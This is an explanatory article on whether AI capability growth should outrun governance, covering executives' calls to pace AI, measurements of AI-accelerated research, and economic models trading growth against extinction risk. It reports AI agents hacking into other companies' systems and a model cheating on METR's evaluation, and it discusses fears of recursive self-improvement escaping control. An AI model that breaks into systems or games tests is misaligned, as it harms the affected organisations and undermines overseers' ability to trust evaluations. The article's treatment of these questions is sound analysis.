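# AI capability growth and governance: whether speed should come first, and whether rules can keep up

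## What is being asked, and who takes which side

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies compete to build more capable systems than their rivals. Legislators, standards bodies and the companies themselves write rules for building and using these systems, but the rules mostly come later. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and executives have argued in public over whether it is acceptable for the rules to come after the systems. In September 2026, several of the competing executives agreed within a single day that AI development should slow down.

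Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), prompted this debate with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published at 10 a.m. US Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the responses. At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI developer, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed work.

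No AI company left the competition. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had spent the preceding week presenting abilities so striking that its leaders spoke of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work. That same week, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives."

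### The question and its terms

The dispute is over whether growth in AI capability should take priority over governance and, if not, whether governance can keep up. Views on the second question affect how much people want to slow development. Someone who thinks governance should lead, but doubts that lawmakers can ever move fast enough, has a reason to want AI development stopped for a while, whereas someone who expects existing institutions to cope has much less reason to slow it.

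*Capability* means what an AI system can do, as measured by tests or by the work it completes. A *frontier developer* is a company building the most capable models of its time, which in 2026 means Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others. *Governance* includes statutes, technical standards, agreements between companies or between states, checks by outsiders, and the rules a company sets for itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, said his company had held back its AI agent Muse over safety and security concerns. Such a decision is also governance, though of a kind that no outsider can enforce.

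On the *growth-first* view, faster capability growth should take priority, and rules should come later or stay light. On the *governance-first* view, capability should advance only as fast as safeguards and institutions can handle.

Amodei and Altman both distinguished pacing from pausing. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability growth without stopping it. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Altman expected progress to stay rapid but wanted it "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to run) have significant costs. A *pause* is a temporary stop to training or improving the most capable models, whereas a ban would have no fixed end.

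Almost everyone in the dispute also claims to want *broad benefit*, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Some mean large total gains. Amodei, for example, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. That forecast does not cover who would get the growth.

Others mean gains that many people share. A large total gain does not guarantee this, because an economy could double in size while the whole increase went to the owners of data centres. Zuckerberg wants people to share access to AI. In an August 2026 essay, he argued that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed" to billions of people, a phrase quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). He named one entity with too much control as the biggest risk, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Giving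 everybody an AI agent would let more people use the technology, but it would not by itself spread the income from it.

Broad benefit can also be read as requiring that the public have a say in what companies build. Even if a handful of executives chose well and shared the proceeds, the public would have had no part in the choice. Religious bodies, civic groups and unions such as the American Federation of Teachers endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Some executives accept the need for a public say, at least in writing. Amodei thinks that society "must have a say" and that slower development would leave time for public debate, while Altman wants government to make any decision to slow down, so that it goes through democratic processes, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported.

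### Four positions

**Build as fast as possible.** Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argues for this most plainly. He told a conference on 15 September that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", stopping only to fix a product they find unsafe, and he called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* summarises a CBS News interview in which he gave the same advice to the United States as a whole. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, is also on this side. So is Zuckerberg, with the qualification that he says Meta will spend most of its computing power on serving users, and not on a race to build AI that improves itself. Their best case is that developers already have a strong motive to make AI agents behave, because customers will abandon agents that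 do not do what they ask, and that a country that slows down gives its adversaries the chance to catch up.

**Treat AI as an ordinary technology and govern its uses.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) clarifies that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their main reason is that a technology changes the world only as fast as people learn it and reorganise their work around it, which takes far longer than inventing it. They therefore think society has time to regulate what people do with AI, and that rules written now against a future superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would probably miss their target.

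Narayanan explained in an O'Reilly article that he expects the same slow pattern even if AI begins to improve itself. A reviewer for Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor object to aggressive frontier-safety laws, such as the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but that their argument leaves room for laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. The legal scholar Kate Klonick made a related argument after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) blamed self-serving hype about rogue machines for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

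**Pace it.** Amodei, Altman and, in outline, Hassabis hold this view, along with many of their employees. They argue that AI has begun to speed up the research that produces more capable AI. Amodei fears that this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. He also thinks extra time would be useful because researchers can now learn from current models how AI goes wrong. He estimates that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

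**Some want to pause or ban advanced AI development.** The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, has campaigned for this since 2023, as has PauseAI, a movement founded that year. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The statement has drawn 134,015 signatures.

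The argument here is that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, and that a mistake might be permanent. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, replied to Zuckerberg's August essay that AI models, including Meta's, had already hacked other companies at least three times. He asked what made Meta think that it or anyone could stay in control (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend), has conceded much of the premise. He wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

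The four positions give different answers to the two questions.

| Position | Should capability growth come first? | Can governance keep up? |
|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | Yes | Customers and companies' own testing do most of the work; new laws are unnecessary |
| Ordinary technology | There is little need to choose, because adoption is slow | Yes, if rules address uses |
| Pace it | No | Only if developers slow down together |
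| Pause it or ban it | No | Only if development of the most powerful systems stops first |

People at the same company can fall into different rows. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement in favour of tools for pacing in the same week that Zuckerberg argued the other way. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new frontier models entirely, which puts them closer to Sanders than to their own chief executives.

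### From the pause letter to the autumn of 2026

The public dispute took shape on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. It said that decisions about whether to build minds that might replace humans "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

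The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Within days, the organisers had to explain in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that they were not proposing to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. The leading labs kept training models. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

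Three years later, on 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each argued in writing that frontier AI needed regulation, a convergence that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a first.

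On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They wrote that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

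The signatories included senior staff as well as junior, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the newer company Thinking Machines. Schulman added that the labs should begin designing such mechanisms themselves without waiting for Washington. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Stan counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and one version of the statement's own page lists 1,171. A day after publication the number had passed 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*; Semafor gave it as 1,224. Zuckerberg, meanwhile, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and said he was surprised by how much doom he found in the debate.

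The September endorsements went further than the July statement because the company heads now said that the frontier needed pacing, not just that somebody should prepare the tools. Sacks objected the same night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, their appeal was a bid for *regulatory capture*, meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Two days later, President Donald Trump and Huang agreed in opposing AI regulation during a surprise phone call at a public event, according to the Korean report *"Pace AI" versus "Solve It with Technology"* (Jeong, 2026). Zuckerberg's objection followed on 15 September. Amodei had himself conceded in the essay that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

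The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November their leaders appealed for limits again. Amodei published a second essay with proposals for Congress. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each further step. Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, while the models kept growing more powerful.

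## How fast AI capability is growing, and what could limit it

Building a more capable model takes chips, electricity and skilled people. Chips and electricity supply computing power, or compute. Researchers use some of it for experiments with new training methods and some for the long training runs that produce a new model. The research group Epoch AI tracks the industry, and its report *AI in 2030* treats compute as the key to AI progress, with better algorithms and data also important.

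Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips. A training method that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls such discoveries "compute multipliers", Anthropic's term, and treats capability as the product of these multipliers and the compute used in training. A company with ten times the chips and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the *effective compute*.

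### How AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement begins when a model helps researchers by writing and running the code for experiments, so they can test more ideas in a week. Some of those ideas are compute multipliers, which achieve the same performance with less compute. The company uses them to train its next model, which can then do a larger share of the research for the model after it. If each round shortens the next, progress accelerates even if the company doesn't buy chips any faster.

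Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much help AI must give researchers for overall progress to double. The arithmetic also shows why progress need not accelerate without limit when AI helps with AI research. If chips and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means four units. If chips still contribute one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates two to three times.

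Faster thinking alone will not achieve that, because researchers must test their ideas and every test uses chips. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, and they reach the hard ones sooner when they work faster. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff there informally report a factor of twelve.

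A tenfold gain in labour therefore doubles the pace of progress. On the same assumptions, quadrupling the original pace would require seven units from methods, which would take 49 times the labour even if new ideas got no harder to find. Better models might supply that labour, since AI does a growing share of it. But if each new model adds less research labour than the next improvement requires, the feedback loop slows down.

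Some steps are also hard to automate, so a huge speedup in one step can make the whole job only modestly faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) worked out what the figure would mean if the new code were as good as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI gave them no help with the rest, their total output under a model of the kind Cotra uses would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the old level. The estimate would be higher if AI also helped with other tasks, and lower if some of the added code were padding.

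Tom's Hardware reported that in June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. Anthropic's October securities filing put Claude's share of September's contributions above 90%. The company also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate is more informative than the code figures, but it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

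The closest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the METR staff. Their main index gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

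The estimate calls for caution because it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much on trust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but Anthropic's own safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at 2.

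### What the main measures record

Chips are the easiest input to count. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Some evidence points to a further slowdown, though Epoch AI finds it statistically insignificant and thinks it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Newer hardware also does more with each unit of raw computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute itself grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure inputs, so they do not show how capable the resulting models are.

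Existing AI abilities are quickly becoming more affordable. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another, and other work that found a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Falling prices matter for broad access and misuse, but last year's abilities could become nearly free without any improvement in the best available model.

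Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. The top score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The pace picked up around April 2024, when developers were starting to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI checked four measures for acceleration and found it in three.

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure and the most often misread. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and that agents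 usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the GPT-4 of March 2023 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a human three and a half minutes. The table in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours by April 2026, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At 80% reliability the same model managed only about three hours, which is the more relevant figure for deciding how much work to hand over unchecked.

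By then the test was running out of hard tasks, and METR regards results above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated. METR (2026) got a horizon of 11 hours when it counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success, and considered neither figure robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

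Critics disagree about how far to trust METR's time horizon trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. A straight line on METR's chart therefore does not show that AI's underlying ability is improving steadily. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, which would make any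 claim that AI is improving exponentially a claim about a particular test.

The most damaging comparison for METR's chart uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks AI completes in their own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% reliability. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam found that the gap was widening. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking, which makes them easier than real work. But anyone who reads a horizon of "a working week" off the chart and plans staffing around it will greatly overestimate how much work AI can do.

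### What a doubling time implies

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth within a few years. Something that doubles every *D* days multiplies by 2^(365/*D*) in a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. At 196 days, the horizon doubles about 1.86 times a year, so it grows 2^1.86, or 3.6-fold. The table projects each rate over three years, starting from a task that takes one working week.

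| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | A one-week task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold | 11 months |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 330-fold | 6 years |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1,020-fold | 20 years |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 5,050-fold | 97 years |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period, so people who read the same chart but choose different starting years can expect either an assistant for long projects or a system that does a century of work unaided. The last row is arithmetic rather than a forecast, because it assumes that a rate fitted to a short stretch of data would hold for three years, on tasks far longer than any in the test.

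### Could growth continue without limits?

Nothing physical grows without limits, and the inputs to AI are already large. The useful question is which of them would slow growth soon.

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) examined 500 systems and found that their power needs doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. The largest in March 2025 needed 300 megawatts. Three more doublings would take the leading site to 2.4 gigawatts, enough for two million households. That would require new power stations and grid connections, but it is conceivable for one site.

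Epoch AI reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply, and growth has already fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold. Developers have partly made up for this by concentrating the chips they have at single sites. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the industry's quarterly additions. This allows larger training runs for a while but doesn't add to the total supply.

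Money may limit AI growth sooner than electricity does. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they must increasingly borrow or draw on reserves. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and is running at about $40 billion a year. Three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year. Investors will not fund that unless revenue grows on a similar scale, so the fourfold pace has to slow well before it reaches physical limits.

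Whether training data is scarce now depends on the kind of work. Much recent progress comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. In coding and mathematics a program can check the answers, so developers can produce practice material in bulk. The method works poorly where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction, because developers lack a cheap and reliable way to grade judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that top its index, on its own employees' work, and none met its standard for staff.

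The remaining limit is research returns, on which the loop depends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. This is evidence against the expectation that the loop would soon stall, although it covers about a year at a single company. If returns hold up, better methods could let a company keep its pace for some time after growth in its chip budget slows. If returns weaken, the financial and physical limits matter much more.

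### Forecasts of arrival and why they disagree

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which moved the group's forecasts much earlier. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

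METR's assessment was the biggest source of the revision. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The group's methods give dates more than a year apart. Extending the trend in staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, though these estimates may be too high. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. Its date is earlier partly because it includes further gains from automation, which the simple trend leaves out.

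The group's forecasts have a mixed record. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their scenario was too fast, but much closer than any forecast of stagnation. The group also distrusts some of its own methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to fully automated coding, and they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

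The AI Futures Project and its critics disagree most about judgement. Naam argues that the original *AI 2027* scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project expects gains in AI research to continue until models also choose research directions better than people do, and then to spread to other work. Someone who puts more weight on METR's useless test designs, or on the short tasks in OpenAI's and Google's internal data, will expect a long wait before models can choose directions that well. One of the group's simplest forecasting methods relies on *research taste*, the skill of picking which experiments are worth running. Extending its recent growth in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027.

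## What going faster gains and what it risks

If a superhuman AI researcher might arrive as early as 2027, it matters whether sooner is better than later. Economists and philosophers usually begin by imagining a single decision-maker who sets the pace for everyone, although rival companies and states do not make that choice together. Judging whether a race is too fast requires some idea of the pace people would choose if there were no race.

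### The cost of delay

The growth-first case starts from the fact that people die during any delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to surgery for severe heart disease, where the patient may die on the operating table but refusing the operation is also dangerous.

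His simplest model offers only two options: launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age a little over 30. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If a launch kills everybody at once with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

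(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high because it assumes 1,400 years of remaining life. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%. The argument for accepting extreme risks therefore depends on superintelligence nearly ending ageing, not just improving medicine in familiar ways.

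The rule also assumes that nothing else would lengthen lives much. Bostrom recognises that an anti-ageing treatment from weaker AI, or from ordinary research, would greatly reduce the number of deaths during a delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at today's death rates.

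### When waiting pays

Few people who want to slow AI down want to give it up for good, so a more useful model assumes that safety research reduces the risk during a delay. Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the launch risk by about five percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but this adds only about half that much to their overall risk of death, because half of those who die would have been killed by the launch anyway. The delay therefore prevents far more deaths than it adds.

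It stops winning as the risk falls, because a tenth of a small risk is not worth much. In Bostrom's model the right moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If *r* is zero, the formula gives 97% again, because waiting doesn't reduce the risk. The table shows other cases.

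| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the column for a 50% starting risk, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while safety barely improves, and if it is very fast, the safety work is soon done. Long waits are favoured only when progress falls between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

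Bostrom tests the result against other assumptions and finds that the general pattern holds, though individual answers can change enormously. In the table, the best policy with a 50% risk and 1% progress a year is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, a common assumption in economics, the best policy becomes a 29-year wait, because distant centuries of life no longer count for much. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, launching at once is best again. Anyone who wants a date from this model has to settle questions about the value of life that have no agreed answer.

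His most practical suggestion is to develop the advanced system quickly and then hold it back from full deployment for some months or a few years, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the safety work. He therefore expects a burst of rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, then diminishing returns. On these assumptions, this plan is often the best one. The pause should be short if the system keeps passing tests and longer if it keeps failing them.

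People have different interests within this framework. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill gains little from a safer launch in 15 years, while a healthy 20-year-old will probably live to benefit from it. Poor people have less to lose from a risky early launch and more to gain, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the optimal delay.

### People not yet born

All of this counts only people alive today, whereas Bostrom had earlier become known for emphasising future lives. *Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that a technologically advanced civilisation could support a vast number of happy lives, so every year of delay in reaching that stage loses an enormous amount of wellbeing. But it concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

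Suppose humanity could flourish for another 100 million years. A ten-year delay would lose one ten-millionth of that future, so it would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in ten million. With a future that long, the deaths of people now alive barely affect the calculation, which reverses the conclusion that growth should come first. In 2003 Bostrom thought that even utilitarians concerned only with existing people "should accept a modified version of this conclusion", but his 2026 calculations for that group often favour an early launch.

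Haggstrom, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, attacks the 2026 paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that restricting the analysis to existing people lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as a mere exercise. He also objects that the model measures years of healthy life and leaves out most of what people want, including the survival of later generations. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

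Bostrom has answered similar criticism by saying that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He isolates one consideration to see what follows from it, which is normal practice in philosophy, and he writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means the 97% figure should carry little weight in an actual decision, because the considerations he sets aside, above all future generations and consent, mostly favour waiting.

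Another difficulty with the model is that its rule can approve outcomes that hardly anyone would call an improvement. Bostrom notes that the risk figure could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Read that way, the rule would approve a launch that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100 if the other four lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56.

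### How much danger growth is worth

Most executives who want faster AI talk more about prosperity than about living for centuries. The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs that prosperity against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024). He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for every year that people use it, and asks how long they should keep using it.

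The calculation requires a dollar value for a year of life. Economists infer a value of about $250,000 from what Americans typically pay to avoid small risks of death, which is around six times what the average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing life, which is worth six times consumption. The expected loss is therefore 6% of consumption, less than the gain, so people should go on. As they get richer, however, each year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to a further gain in consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

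How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before the value of a year of life reaches ten times consumption. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction adds up to one in three.

If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, so total wellbeing approaches a ceiling. On Jones's numbers, infinite riches would raise an average American's wellbeing from 6 units to 7. In that case, people should use the AI for only four and a half years, growing 57% richer and accepting a total risk of 4%. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from the first year is 12%, which is more than the gain, and people should never start, whichever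 value of γ is right.

Jones also calculated the largest one-time risk worth taking for a permanent change, using constant growth of 2% a year as the baseline.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and lifespans of 200 years instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
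| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Higher values of γ are more plausible. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer a value above 1 because most estimates of how individuals respond to risk lie there. They therefore find that a planner acting for humanity might refuse to develop transformative AI if the danger could not be eliminated. They warn that the few company heads and politicians who are likely to make the decision may be much more willing to gamble than the people they decide for.

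If the higher values are right, prosperity alone justifies very little extinction risk, while longer lives justify a great deal. Jones explains that extra years of life and risk of death are measured in the same units, so the extra years don't count for less against the risk as people get richer. Bostrom's thresholds are so high for the same reason, so an executive who promises rapid growth but no large increase in lifespan cannot use them to justify the risk.

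Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on what AI provides. In Jones's model, if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future generations count for more. If it also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all those generations would live longer. The apparent conflict with Bostrom's 2003 argument arises because a society that refuses AI never gets the longer lives in Jones's model, whereas in Bostrom's argument it gets them later. People who expect a pause to become a permanent ban therefore have a reason to accept much more risk than people who expect it to end.

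### How much to spend on safety

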